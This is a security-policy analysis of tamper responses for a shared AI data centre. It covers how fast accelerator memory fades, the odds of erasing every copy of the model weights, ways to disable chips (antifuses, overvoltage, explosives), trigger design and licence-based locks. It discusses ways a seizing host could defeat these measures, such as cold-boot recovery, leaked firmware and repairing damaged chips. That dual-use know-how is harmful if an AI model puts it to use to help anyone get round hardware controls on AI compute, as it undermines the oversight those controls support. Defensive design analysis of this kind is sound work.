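If an accelerator loses power before it can overwrite its memory, the weights fade gradually. Its main memory is dynamic memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory normally refreshes each cell every 32 or 64 milliseconds, but most cells can hold their data much longer without a refresh. *PULSAR* gives a range from several seconds to minutes.

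Temperature strongly affects how long a memory chip keeps its data without power. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) tested 368 memory chips of a type common in mobile devices and found that failures to retain data rose about tenfold with every 10 °C increase. At that rate, cooling a chip by 30 °C would reduce failures about a thousandfold. However, the pattern held for gaps between refreshes of up to about four seconds, so it may not apply to a power cut of several minutes. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment in which a chip at −50 °C kept 99.9% of its data for minutes.

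The processor die also contains static memory (SRAM). *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) reports that little data in SRAM survives a brief loss of power, even at very low temperatures. That makes SRAM a better place for keys, but it keeps its contents as long as it has power, so a restart does not clear it if the attacker can keep it powered. A secret can also leave a lasting imprint on the cells that stored it. A device can reduce this risk by regularly moving or changing its keys.

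An attacker might recover data even from a chip that blocks their software. *Chypothermia* (2026) proposes reading data that memory has retained in extreme cold, without running any code on the chip. This attack would need a laboratory and direct access to the silicon, both of which a host government could arrange.

A designer can't use these measurements to work out how long an accelerator's weights would last, and nobody appears to have published equivalent results for the stacked memory beside an accelerator's die. That memory should be a harder target than an ordinary memory module, because it runs hot, which should make data fade faster, and because nobody can unplug it and move it to another machine. But a host with unlimited access could try to cool it, so a manufacturer should measure retention across a wide range of temperatures before claiming that a power cut erases the weights.

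Partial fading is not enough to destroy either keys or weights. *On recovering block cipher secret keys in the cold boot attack setting* (2022) describes algorithms that reconstruct a key from a copy containing errors, so a device has to erase its keys deliberately. Weights may be even easier to recover. If 0.1% of the bits in each copy were wrong and the errors were independent, taking the majority of three copies would reduce the error rate to about three in a million, and the example site has far more than three copies.

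*CODIC* (2021) proposes memory that destroys its contents when the power comes back on. An attacker normally has to power up the memory to read it, so the erasure doesn't need to finish before the power fails. This would complement an overwrite well at the example site. It would not help against an attacker who kept the accelerator running throughout, and accelerator makers would need to build this feature into their memory.

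### The odds of erasing every copy

So far the aim has been to erase one accelerator, but the site has to erase all 1,680 copies of the model. Suppose each copy is spread over six accelerators in the same way, with one-sixth of the model in each, and that each accelerator has a 0.1% chance of failing to erase. The chance that a particular sixth survives somewhere is

*1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,680 ≈ 0.814*

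or about 81%. The chance that all six survive is

*0.814^6 ≈ 0.29*

or about 29%. On average, only ten accelerators would fail to erase, yet the host would have nearly a one-in-three chance of recovering the entire model. It would have a 69% chance of getting at least five of the six parts, and could then use the site's own computing capacity to try to retrain the missing one.

| Chance that an accelerator fails to erase | Chance that a particular sixth survives | Chance that a complete model survives |
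|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 81% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 15% | About 1 in 73,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.7% | About 1 in 47 billion |

Each tenfold improvement in reliability greatly reduces the chance of losing the complete model, because the host needs six separate failures, one for each part. To keep that chance below one in a million, each accelerator would have to fail no more than about once in 16,000 attempts.

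All of this assumes that the failures are independent, which real failures often aren't. Accelerators that share a power supply may all lose power together, and a fault in the erasure software could affect every accelerator at the site. The next table keeps each accelerator's chance of failure at 0.1% but changes which ones fail together:

| What fails together | Chance that a complete model survives |
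|---|---|
| Nothing; each accelerator fails independently | 29% |
| The six accelerators that hold one copy | 81% |
| All 72 accelerators in a rack | 13% |
| The whole site | 0.1% |

Failures in groups of six are the worst, because every failure leaves a complete copy. Larger groups fail less often, although each failure leaves more copies. The 0.1% in the last row covers only accidental failures. If a host finds a way to prevent erasure on one accelerator, it will use it on at least five more, and the calculation no longer applies.

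The partners could improve these odds by spreading each copy of the model across more accelerators. If each rack held one copy divided among all 72 accelerators, each accelerator would hold about 14 GB of weights and use the rest of its memory for requests in progress. Ten independent failures would leave the host with at most ten of the 72 parts, about 14% of the model. Each accelerator could also overwrite its weights in under two milliseconds. This arrangement doesn't protect against the failure of a whole rack, so the designers would still need to give each rack backup power and test it. Splitting the weights between sites would protect the model more, but methods for doing that are less developed.

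One advantage of erasure is that the partners can test it without damaging the hardware. If the whole site erased itself five times without a failure, there would be 50,400 successful attempts. Assuming failures are independent, this would give 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 16,800. The tests should include cutting the power when this is likely to disrupt the erasure, since an orderly shutdown is a poor simulation of a break-in. Even these tests would mostly reveal faults, so the partners would also have to hire skilled attackers to look for ways to prevent the erasure.

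### What the host keeps

Even if erasure succeeds, the host still has 10,080 working accelerators to use, sell or study. Petrie and Aarne therefore treat deleting data and keys as a defence against the theft of confidential data, not against further use of the chips.

Erasure also cannot reach weights that the host has already copied. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* tries to prevent such copying by physically limiting how fast data can leave the area that contains the weights. At 10 kilobytes a second, a terabyte would take more than three years to get out. But the standard assumes that the model is much larger than the output people need from it, which may not be true at a large site serving many users. If each of the 1,680 copies of the model produced 5 kilobytes of text a second, the site would need to send out 8.4 megabytes a second, enough to carry out a terabyte of weights in about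 33 hours.

The limit is therefore better suited to a research site than to one that answers requests from a whole country. At either kind of site, the partners would have to put the device that enforces the limit in its own enclosure, or the host could bypass it.

### Restoring the model from backups

The partners can recover from an erasure if they have kept a backup of the model elsewhere. After a false alarm, they can check the machines, send their parts of the key again and reload the weights. If each of the 44 false alarms a year in the radio example took one rack out of service for an hour, the site would lose less than 0.01% of its computing time. A response that also erased a chip's signing key would take more work to recover from, because the partners would have to inspect the chip and give it a new identity before they trusted it again.

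The partners need a backup even if the sensors never raise a false alarm, because the host could trigger the erasure on purpose to deprive them of the model. OCP explicitly excludes this kind of attack by someone with physical access from the scope of L.O.C.K.

A backup gives thieves another target that the tamper response at the site can't erase. But it is much easier to protect than a running model. Nobody has to decrypt it until the partners need it, so it can stay in ordinary encrypted storage while a small, low-heat device like those banks use protects the key. The backup should have a different key from the site's drives. Otherwise, anyone who stole the backup's key could also read the encrypted weights that the host had kept.

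The partners then have to decide how many of them it should take to unlock the backup. Suppose the five governments split its key among themselves, and the host leaves with one part. Suppose also that each of the other four has a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to help with a recovery, and a 5% chance of leaking its part to the host, all independently:

| Parts needed to unlock the backup | Chance that the partners can restore the model without the host | Chance that the host can assemble the key |
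|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Four of five | 81% | 0.05% |

Requiring four parts makes theft far less likely, but any one of the remaining partners can prevent a recovery. Requiring three parts seems better if the partners fear losing the model more than the host getting it. After a seizure, they can reduce the risk of theft by re-encrypting the backup with a new key and destroying their parts of the old one, so that the host's part becomes useless.

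Where to keep the backup is both a political and a technical question, because whichever partner stores it also becomes a holder. The partners would still need somewhere to run the model, and replacing the site's computing capacity would take another 10,080 accelerators.

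## Disabling the accelerator permanently

Erasing keys and weights leaves the host with 10,080 working accelerators, on which it can run a model of its own. To prevent this, the tamper response also has to stop the accelerators from computing. In Petrie and colleagues' design, tampering always wipes the chip's secrets, but disabling the chip is optional.

Disablement is useful only on a chip that already has a lock, such as one that lets the accelerator run only while the partners keep renewing a licence. The host could let the licence expire or try to cut out the circuit that checks it. Disablement is meant to ensure that tampering with the circuit also leaves the host with an accelerator that doesn't run. Today's accelerators have no such lock, so the host could reset and use them without touching an enclosure or triggering a sensor.

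### Four ways to disable a chip

Petrie and Aarne discuss withholding data that the chip needs at start-up. They also discuss damaging the chip by switching antifuses, applying excessive voltage from stored charge, or igniting a reactive material. Explosives are another possibility and are grouped here with reactive materials as physical destruction.

| | Start-up key or calibration data | Antifuses | Overvoltage | Physical destruction |
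|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it ruins | Data only; the silicon still works | Circuits throughout the die | Whatever the surge reaches | The die, if enough force or heat reaches it |
| Can it be retrofitted? | Not effectively, because customers already have working firmware | No | Yes | Probably |
| Power source | Very little, or none with a PUF enclosure | A high-voltage supply, which needs protection too | Charge stored during normal operation | A small pulse; the material holds the rest of the energy |
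| Could a state repair the chip? | Yes, with a leaked copy of the data | Only with many delicate edits | Yes, if the die survived | Not if the die shattered |
| Hazards | No physical ones | Few | Smoke, heat and stored charge | Injury and fire |
| Built and tested? | Related schemes, on other chips | Antifuses are common, but not for this purpose | On a storage drive and a small key circuit | Eight explosive trials on graphics chips |

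With any of these methods, the accelerator should erase its memory first. Destroying the processor immediately also destroys the circuit that overwrites the memory, so the weights stay in memory until they fade. Waiting about 25 milliseconds would allow time for the overwrite.

### Withholding the start-up key

The least destructive option is to encrypt each accelerator's firmware with a key derived from its PUF enclosure, so that a breach stops the accelerator from starting. It is also the cheapest to reverse after a false alarm, because the manufacturer could repair the enclosure and supply a newly encrypted copy of the firmware.

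Unfortunately, the host may be able to reverse it too, since one leaked copy of the unencrypted firmware could revive all 10,080 accelerators. Suppose 200 people at the manufacturer can copy the firmware, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any year. Over four years, the chance of at least one leak is

*1 − 0.999^800 ≈ 0.55*

or about 55%. Checking the manufacturer's signature doesn't help, because the leaked copy is genuine. A stricter chip could refuse any firmware that it had not decrypted itself. The host would then have to get past that check on every chip, perhaps by disturbing the voltage, which Petrie and Aarne describe as the most common physical attack on start-up checks.

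NVIDIA lost control of a similar lock in 2021, although nothing was stolen. Its new RTX 3060 graphics card was designed to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the company accidentally released a driver, the software that controls the card, without the full throttling code. The cards accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. NVIDIA withdrew it, but people already had copies, which did not expire. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows and a few other checks still worked. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reports that NVIDIA later updated the lock for cards shipped from mid-May, leaving earlier cards unchanged.

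Some chips store a minimum firmware version and will not run anything older, so a manufacturer can block a leaked version by raising the minimum. But this works only on chips that have received the new minimum, and a host that has seized the site can decline further updates.

Giving each chip its own key isn't enough if all the keys decrypt to the same secret. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) describes this weakness in EPIC, a scheme meant to stop factories from making unauthorised copies of a chip. Each chip's key is a copy of one common key, encrypted for that chip. The chip decrypts it to recover the common key, which unlocks every chip of that design. The paper's attack recovers the common key directly, without access to a working chip.

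Calibration data could avoid this because it can differ from chip to chip. *Locking by Untuning* demonstrates the idea on an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a continuous signal into numbers. The converter has 194 bits of settings and fails to meet its specification if they are wrong. One chip's settings would not necessarily work on another, but the scheme protects the chips only while the procedure for finding the settings stays secret. If the host obtained that procedure and needed an hour per accelerator, 20 test stations could restore the site in three weeks. Accelerators are mostly digital, so a designer would first have to show that losing the calibration data stops them from working and doesn't just slow them down.

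Withholding a start-up key may therefore be enough to stop a thief with no contacts at the manufacturer, but it is better to assume that this would only delay a government with an intelligence service.

### Switching antifuses across the die

Antifuses can disable the accelerator by physically damaging it. Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding thousands or millions of them throughout the chip and designing it to work only when a particular pattern of them is switched. When a sensor detects tampering, the chip would permanently switch large numbers of them. To repair it, the host would have to edit the die in a great many places, and the features are too small for most editing tools.

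This method can work even if many individual antifuses fail. If a chip has 10,000 antifuses and each has a 10% chance of failing to switch, about 9,000 will still switch, and the host will have to repair each one. But the antifuses must affect thousands of separate circuits, as Petrie's distributed security blocks do. If they all feed a single signal that stops the chip, the host has to repair only that signal.

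The antifuses also share a power supply. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that writing to them requires a high-voltage source outside the security block, which an attacker may be able to disable. One failed supply could leave all 10,000 antifuses unwritten, so a tamper response would need a protected supply with its own stored energy, and preferably more than one.

Speed could be another difficulty. If each antifuse took 10 microseconds and the chip switched them one at a time, 10,000 would take a tenth of a second, but a million would take 10 seconds. A designer could have the chip switch many at once, which would require a larger power supply, or start with those that do the most damage.

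Nobody can add antifuses to an accelerator after it leaves the factory. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that getting a hardware change into all leading designs would take one to four years. Allowing for how long older chips remain useful, they expect 3.7 to 7.9 years to pass before the modified chips displace them in frontier development.

NVIDIA, the leading manufacturer, also opposes a built-in off-switch. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it writes that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches" and argues that such controls create a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. It mainly objects to remote disablement without the user's knowledge or consent. The tamper response that Petrie and colleagues propose has no remote trigger, and its owner would know about it. But NVIDIA also objects to any hardwired kill switch as a permanent flaw beyond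 the user's control, so it would probably take a large customer or a law to change its position.

### Overvoltage and repair

Overvoltage requires less help from the chipmaker. Capacitors charge while the accelerator runs normally and discharge into critical parts of the chip if someone tampers with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it leaves the main die unchanged.

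At least one storage drive already uses this principle. CNX Software's *P250Q-M80 M.2 NVMe SSD supports one-click data destruction by software or hardware* (2025) describes a TEAMGROUP drive that can erase its data with software or permanently destroy itself. According to The FPS Review's *TEAMGROUP Goes Mission Impossible with One-Click Self-Destructing SSD*, the drive destroys itself with a high-voltage surge, which a button or a preset event can trigger.

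*Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) describes a PUF circuit from the University of Vermont and the chipmaker Marvell that destroys itself when the voltage on its supply lines rises. The raised voltage opens gaps in the circuit's wires and breaks down the insulation in its transistors. The circuit can then no longer generate its key, which has the same effect as erasing the key permanently, but the rest of the processor is unharmed.

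These examples don't show that a surge would ruin an accelerator. A 1,200-watt chip running at about one volt draws more than a thousand amperes, and the circuits that feed it are designed to keep the voltage steady. A surge might burn out those circuits and leave the die intact, or ruin only some of the die's processing cores. Manufacturers routinely sell large chips with a few faulty cores switched off, and a capable host might be able to switch off the damaged cores in the same way.

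If the die survives, the host may be able to have the accelerator repaired affordably. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes about a dozen small firms repairing NVIDIA accelerators that US export controls bar the company from servicing. One firm repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, for $1,400 to $2,800 each. The firms' services include diagnosing and repairing memory faults and replacing broken parts.

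At that rate, a single firm could repair all 10,080 accelerators at the example site in about 20 months, for $14 million to $28 million. The same article puts the Chinese price of a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 accelerators at more than 3 million yuan, or about $52,000 per accelerator, so replacing them all would cost at least $527 million. The repair firms mostly deal with ordinary faults in older models, and surge damage could be much harder to fix. But an accelerator that no longer starts may only need new parts, so anyone judging an overvoltage design should ask to see the dies after a test.

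### Eight trials with explosives

Physical destruction is meant to leave nothing to repair. Petrie and Aarne describe covering part of the chip with a reactive material that produces intense local heat, but they consider this more experimental than the electrical methods. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at BSides Las Vegas in August 2025, instead describes tests of explosives on graphics chips and argues that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasing secrets.

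The eight trials gave mixed results:

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Chip shattered or destroyed | 4 |
| Chip dislodged | 1 |
| Chip intact, or no clear effect | 3 |

A dislodged chip may still work after someone reattaches it, so it shouldn't count as destroyed. These results show that a device can release a great deal of destructive force and still leave the chip intact. They don't mean that a finished design would fail half the time, because the set-ups differed and the tests were meant to find one that worked.

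The talk nevertheless calls the approach reliable and suitable for immediate deployment. The components may well explode reliably, but that doesn't show that they reliably destroy an accelerator, and one success in a given set-up is little evidence of how often it would fail. To show with 95% confidence that a design fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need 299 successes in a row. At $52,000 per accelerator, that would destroy about $16 million of hardware. Testers could save money by using chips that had failed factory inspection, as long as these were physically identical to working ones. Erasure is much easier to test because it leaves the hardware unharmed.

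The paper also lists legal and safety barriers. An organisation might need permits to store and handle the devices, trained staff, and safety procedures for installing, maintaining and disposing of the protected hardware. The finished assemblies would have to meet shipping regulations and have containment that protected people even during deliberate tampering. The rules differ between countries. Building and certifying that containment is future work, meant to let people transport and use the hardware without a licence or special handling.

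Technicians at the example site would face these barriers routinely, because they replace about 500 failed accelerators a year and would have to remove an explosive device with each one. The risk of injury is a strong reason to prefer antifuses once chips with them exist.

### What 101 working chips are worth

Suppose that, by whichever method, disablement fails on 1% of the accelerators. The host keeps

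*10,080 × 0.01 ≈ 101*

working chips. When 1% of accelerators fail to erase the weights, a complete copy of the model almost certainly survives. For computing capacity, the same failure rate is close to success, because the host loses 99% of what it seized.

| Chips that fail to disable | Chips the host keeps | Time to do 30 days' work of the whole site | Approximate price of the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
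| 10% | 1,008 | 300 days | $53 million |
| 1% | 101 | 8 years | $5.3 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | 82 years | $0.5 million |

With 101 chips, the host could not train a frontier model in a useful time, because the hardware would be obsolete long before eight years had passed. 101 chips is also about 1% of the 10,000 that Petrie uses as the threshold for large-scale unauthorised use. A host that can buy on the black market could get 101 accelerators for about $5.3 million. If computing capacity were the only concern, it would make little sense to spend much more than that to disable the last 1%.

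But 101 chips are enough to run 16 copies of the shared model. If the host has also stolen the weights, it can use the model immediately, perhaps for military planning or cyberattacks, where a few copies could be valuable. So the partners can accept a 1% failure rate in disablement much more easily if they are confident that erasure has worked.

The surviving chips would take some effort to use. If the failures were independent, the 101 chips would be spread over about 99 of the site's 2,520 trays, and almost every one would be the only working chip in its tray. Those trays would fit into six racks, each with about 17 working accelerators. Technicians could probably move the trays within days.

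If a single design fault affects every accelerator, a 1% failure rate still leaves an average of 101 working, but it means a 99% chance that the host keeps none and a 1% chance that it keeps all 10,080. The partners might prefer a certain loss of 101 accelerators to that risk. They could reduce it by using two disablement methods with separate power supplies and sensors. If each method failed 1% of the time and the failures were independent, only about one accelerator would survive both. These calculations cover only accidental failures, not a host that has found a way to prevent disablement.

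### Spares and salvage

A site that replaces about 500 accelerators a year needs spares, and a three-month supply would be about 126, more than the 101 accelerators that survive in the racks. If the spares are stored in ordinary boxes, the host can more than double its number of working chips by taking them. Spares therefore need the same protection as the accelerators in use. Because they have no mains power, batteries have to power any active sensors and maintain any stored charge for as long as the spares are in storage.

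The disabled accelerators may also be useful for parts. Antifuses would ruin the processor die but could leave the memory and circuit board intact, whereas an explosion would probably destroy more of the package. The host could use the salvaged parts to repair its 101 surviving accelerators. If 5% of them failed permanently each year, 82 would remain after four years, and repairs might save some of the rest. Salvage can't produce new processor dies, so it would help the host keep its remaining capacity for longer but wouldn't add much to it.

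Most of the site would still be useful even if every accelerator were permanently disabled. The host would have 140 racks with power supplies, cooling, host processors and network switches, unless the tamper response had damaged them. If it could buy compatible accelerators, it could refill the racks without building a new data centre. Mechanisms inside an enclosure can do little to prevent this, but the partners can keep the spare accelerators in another member's territory and send them to the site in small batches.

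## Deciding what may trigger destruction

A false alarm that erases a rack's memory delays the partners by about an hour while they reload the model from a backup. One that switches the antifuses permanently disables the accelerators, and the partners lose the rack. But a trigger that hardly ever fires by mistake will also miss some real attacks, so the partners have to decide which error they would rather risk, and who or what may set off the destruction.

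### The price of a false alarm

Suppose that each enclosure at the example site destroys its contents by mistake once in 1,000 years. The average loss is

*10,080 / 1,000 ≈ 10 accelerators a year*

whatever the size of the enclosures, because larger ones raise fewer false alarms but lose more accelerators each time:

| Boundary | False alarms at the site | Accelerators lost each time | Chance of at least one false alarm in four years |
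|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10 a year | 1 | Practically certain |
| Tray | 5 every two years | 4 | Practically certain |
| Rack | 1 in seven years | 72 | 43% |
| Building | 1 in 1,000 years | 10,080 | 0.4% |

Ten accelerators cost about $520,000, or 0.1% of the price of all the site's accelerators. Losing them would matter little at a site with individually sealed chips, since about 500 accelerators fail there every year anyway. With sealed racks, the partners would probably go several years without such a loss and then lose $3.7 million of hardware at once.

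The table understates losses for the larger enclosures, which have more surface to monitor and need more sensors. If each accelerator in a rack had its own sensor with the same error rate, and any of the 72 sensors could destroy the whole rack, the site would lose about 726 accelerators a year, more than it loses to ordinary failures. A sensor that monitors one chip should therefore destroy only that chip.

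Once in 1,000 years is also a demanding target. If each of the 44 false alarms a year in the earlier radio example destroyed a rack, the site would lose nearly a third of its accelerators every year. To meet the target, the radio system could raise only one false alarm in about 315 billion measurements, instead of one in a billion.

### How sure the device should be

Destroying an enclosure makes sense when

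*p × L > (1 − p) × C*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* is the harm if the holder keeps what is inside, and *C* is the cost of destroying it by mistake.

For erasure, *C* is tiny: about an hour of the rack's time, which costs about $107 if the partners spread the price of its accelerators over four years. If the loss of the weights would cost them $500 million, erasing is worthwhile even when only about one alarm in five million is real.

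Disabling a rack by mistake costs $3.7 million. In a real attack, the partners have lost the rack either way, but disabling it denies the host its computing capacity. If the partners would pay three times the rack's price to keep it out of the host's hands, they should disable it only when the alarm has at least a 25% chance of being real. If they would pay ten times the price, the threshold falls to 9%.

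Whether an alarm reaches that level depends on how common real attacks are. If a rack is really broken into once in 1,000 years, only about 0.3% of the alarms in the radio example are real, which is more than enough to justify erasing but far too low to justify disabling. If false alarms also occur only once in 1,000 years, half of the alarms are real.

### Four possible triggers

Each way of triggering destruction gives the holder something to block and a saboteur something to abuse:

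| Trigger | How a holder could block it | How a saboteur could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensors | Get past them, or leave the enclosures shut | Damage an enclosure on purpose |
| Loss of an expected signal | Keep the signal coming, or slow the clock that times the silence | Cut a cable, or stop the service that sends the signal |
| Command from the partners | Disconnect the network | Steal the command keys and destroy the site from abroad |
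| Decision by staff on site | Surprise, arrest or replace them | Bribe, threaten or deceive them |

Local sensors are the hardest triggers to abuse on a large scale. A disgruntled technician could set off the destruction of a rack by drilling one hole in it, but could ruin a good deal of hardware even without a tamper response. An event that affects every enclosure at once, such as an earthquake or a cooling failure, is a greater danger, and a saboteur might cause a cooling failure deliberately.

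A trigger that fires when a signal stops is much harder to block, because the holder can't forge the partners' signatures. The device needs a reliable clock inside its enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their design requirements. But the signal can stop for many innocent reasons. If the device destroyed the accelerators after a day without a signal, and the site lost its connection for longer than that once in ten years, the average loss would be 1,008 accelerators a year, 100 times the loss from the sensors. The saboteur could also trigger destruction just by keeping a cable cut for a day.

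Whoever sends the signal can also abuse it. Petrie and colleagues discuss chips that work only if they can confirm their location by exchanging messages with a trusted landmark. An authority that runs the landmark could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the messages anonymous and letting chips rely on landmarks in several countries. At the example site, any three of the five governments could stop the signal by refusing to sign, while the host could keep it going with two sympathetic partners.

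If destruction requires a command from the partners, people can consider the evidence before they send it. However, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block any order to stop. A host that has seized the site will disconnect the network, so the command is most likely to work against an honest host that has left it connected.

Requiring three of the five governments to sign the command helps only if their keys are well separated. If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, a thief would get three of them about once in 100,000 years. But if all five governments used the same software, and a flaw had a 1% chance each year of exposing every key, the average loss would be about 101 accelerators a year. That is ten times the loss from the sensors, and the whole site would be destroyed in one day.

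Staff on site can tell a fire drill from an armed takeover, which no sensor can do. They would have to be the partners' own people, and the host could surround them before they acted. Giving them a destruct button would also make them targets. Requiring two people to press it together would reduce the risk of bribery and error, but the host would then have to stop only one of them to prevent destruction.

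### Why the flexHEG design has no remote trigger

Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design keeps tamper detection and response fully self-contained and separate from the supervising processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. The supervising processor has to accept messages and software updates from outside, which gives attackers a way in. If it could also trigger destruction, one flaw in its software might let an attacker destroy every accelerator that used the design.

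The separation also makes it unnecessary to define "kill switch", because the circuit takes no messages. The original idea was to limit what any future update could do, so that owners could be sure nobody would later add a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this, because someone would have to write a definition precise enough for a chip to check.

Cutting the wires between the two parts may not be enough, however. An intruder who controlled an accelerator's software remotely might set off its temperature and voltage sensors by switching it abruptly between idle and full load. Before calling a response self-contained, a designer should run the most extreme workloads the chip can run and check that none of them triggers the response.

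The drawback of self-containment is that nothing happens when the host seizes the building but leaves the enclosures shut. Soldiers can expel the inspectors and guard the doors without setting off any sensor. The accelerators keep running, and no partner can send a command to erase the model or destroy the hardware.

Expiring licences partly fill this gap. Petrie and colleagues regard a time-limited licence as the only reliable remote off-switch, because it works even if no message gets through. Their three-month update interval is adjustable, so the partners could shorten it for a site that worried them. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who devised the original concept, suggests that a quorum might update the rules as often as every 10 minutes, partly for emergencies. A 10-minute licence would give a host that openly seized the hardware very little time to use it freely, but it would also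 stop the site whenever the connection failed for more than 10 minutes.

Davidad wants the design to work even with equipment that lets data in but physically prevents any from going out. Renewals could then arrive by broadcast as well as by cable, so a saboteur would have to block several routes at once. He also wants hardware that is physically attacked to "fail bricked", leaving neither usable computing nor readable data. This is in tension with his other requirement, that the owner should be certain the authorities have no secret way to shut the hardware down.

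Once the licence expires, the host has 10,080 intact accelerators that will not run, and unlimited time to study them. The partners could add a timer that permanently disables each accelerator after, say, 90 days without a renewal. Any three governments could then destroy the site's accelerators by refusing to sign for 90 days, so the timer is effectively a slow remote trigger, although the delay gives the parties time to negotiate or repair a broken link. The timer seems worth adding only if the partners would rather see the hardware destroyed than wait for a new host government to return it.

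### Lock, erase, disable

The device doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and destroying the chip. It can match the response to the strength of the evidence:

| Response | What sets it off | What the partners must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock: stop computing and clear the weights from memory | An expired licence | Renew the licence and reload the model |
| Erase: also delete the chip's keys | A breach of the rack, or a nearly empty battery | Inspect the hardware and give it new keys |
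| Disable: ruin the chip | A breach of the accelerator's own package after a breach of the rack | Buy a new accelerator |

The lock should clear the weights because they would otherwise remain in powered memory while the host prepared an attack. Reloading them is so easy that there is no reason to wait for stronger evidence.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a less strict lock, in which a chip with an expired licence can still perform a small set of permanently permitted uses, which might include work on small clusters or with approved models. This protects owners against an authority that withholds licences unfairly, but it suits the example site poorly. A host that had stolen the weights would need only six accelerators to run the shared model, so the permitted uses would have to exclude running that model on such a small cluster.

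A staged response can't always wait for outside confirmation, because a tool that has broken through the rack may reach a chip within seconds. If each accelerator has its own sealed package inside the sealed rack, a breach of the package can serve as confirmation. A breach of the rack alone triggers erasure. If a package's sensors then detect a breach within a day of the rack's alarm, the device disables that accelerator.

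Combining the alarms makes accidental destruction rare. If each package raises one false alarm per 1,000 years, the site would have about 10 a year. In the radio example, each rack spends about 0.09% of its time within a day of a false alarm. If the two kinds of alarm were independent, the site would lose one accelerator by mistake about every 115 years. An earthquake could set off both, so the real rate would be higher.

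The weakness is that an attacker who gets past the rack's sensors unnoticed can then tamper with the package without triggering the chip's destruction. The device would still erase the chip's keys, and the attacker would still have to defeat the lock, but the silicon would survive. Partners who cared mostly about computing capacity might prefer to let the package's sensors trigger destruction on their own and accept the loss of 10 accelerators a year.

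### Transport, repair and operation

The device needs separate settings for transport, repair and operation, because the same reading can mean different things in each. For example, a hard knock is normal in a lorry but alarming in a running rack.

During transport, the accelerator should hold no weights and be unable to compute. Its sensors can then be set to tolerate cold, vibration and long delays. If they detect a breach, deleting the identity key is enough, because the partners will refuse to admit a chip without it. Any stored charge for destroying the chip can stay disconnected until installation, which makes handling safer. Disabling computation also stops the host from using chips in the transport state to avoid the stricter settings.

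Repair is the most dangerous state, because it allows someone to open the rack. At least three governments should have to approve each opening, and each approval should cover one named rack for only a few hours. After the rack has erased its secrets and unlocked, the accelerators' own packages should stay armed. If each rack were opened once a year for four hours, at least one rack would be open about 6% of the time. A host that seized the site at a random moment would therefore probably find every rack shut. Even if it timed the seizure to coincide with a repair, it would find only one rack open, containing 72 accelerators.

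In the operating state, all the sensors are active and the licence must be current. The governments should have to sign any change from this state to another. Otherwise the host could switch a rack to the transport state while it was still running.

### Permissive action links on nuclear weapons

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons decades earlier. By the early 1960s the United States had stationed many of its weapons on the territory of NATO allies, some of them loaded on allied aircraft with few American guards. In June 1962, President Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, which required permissive action links on the weapons assigned to NATO, including those with American forces. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

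Later versions lock the weapon after too many wrong codes, and some designs can disable it. The US Defense Department's Nuclear Matters Handbook also describes two separate protections that some weapons have. One lets people disable essential components without an explosion. The other senses unauthorised access and automatically damages critical components. Weapons designers therefore use both a staff trigger and a sensor trigger, and they keep the sensor trigger for physical intrusion.

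Limiting attempts makes sense for a short code that someone might guess. The signature on an accelerator's licence is far too long to guess, so a limit would add almost no security and would let a saboteur disable chips by sending them invalid licences. A limit would help with a block like the one in Petrie's design, where an eavesdropper might eventually have to guess only 25 bits. Allowing ten attempts would cut the eavesdropper's chance of forging a licence to about one in 3.4 million. Petrie's one-second wait between attempts gives weaker protection, but it can't destroy anything.

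The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways that matter to the five governments. A nuclear weapon is almost never in use, and its lock has to work when someone tries to arm it. An accelerator is useful only while it runs, and by then the model is already unlocked. American custodians stay with the weapons and can disable them, while the partners may have nobody in the building. The United States would also try to recover a stolen weapon, so the lock mainly has to delay the thief until then. Finally, the host has thousands of accelerators to practise on, while a thief can't easily obtain identical warheads.

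Permissive action links are good evidence that a government will accept disabling devices in its most valuable equipment when it controls the codes. They are weaker evidence that five governments would trust one another with such devices, or that a private buyer would trust any of those governments.

### Objections from chipmakers and buyers

The best-known objection comes from NVIDIA, whose chips such a scheme would most likely need. The company published its statement against kill switches in August 2025, days after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged backdoors in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). NVIDIA was responding to US proposals for built-in controls and to Chinese suspicions that such controls already existed.

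NVIDIA compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a government backdoor. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence reduced people's trust in the systems that used it. NVIDIA also lists what its processors are used in, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

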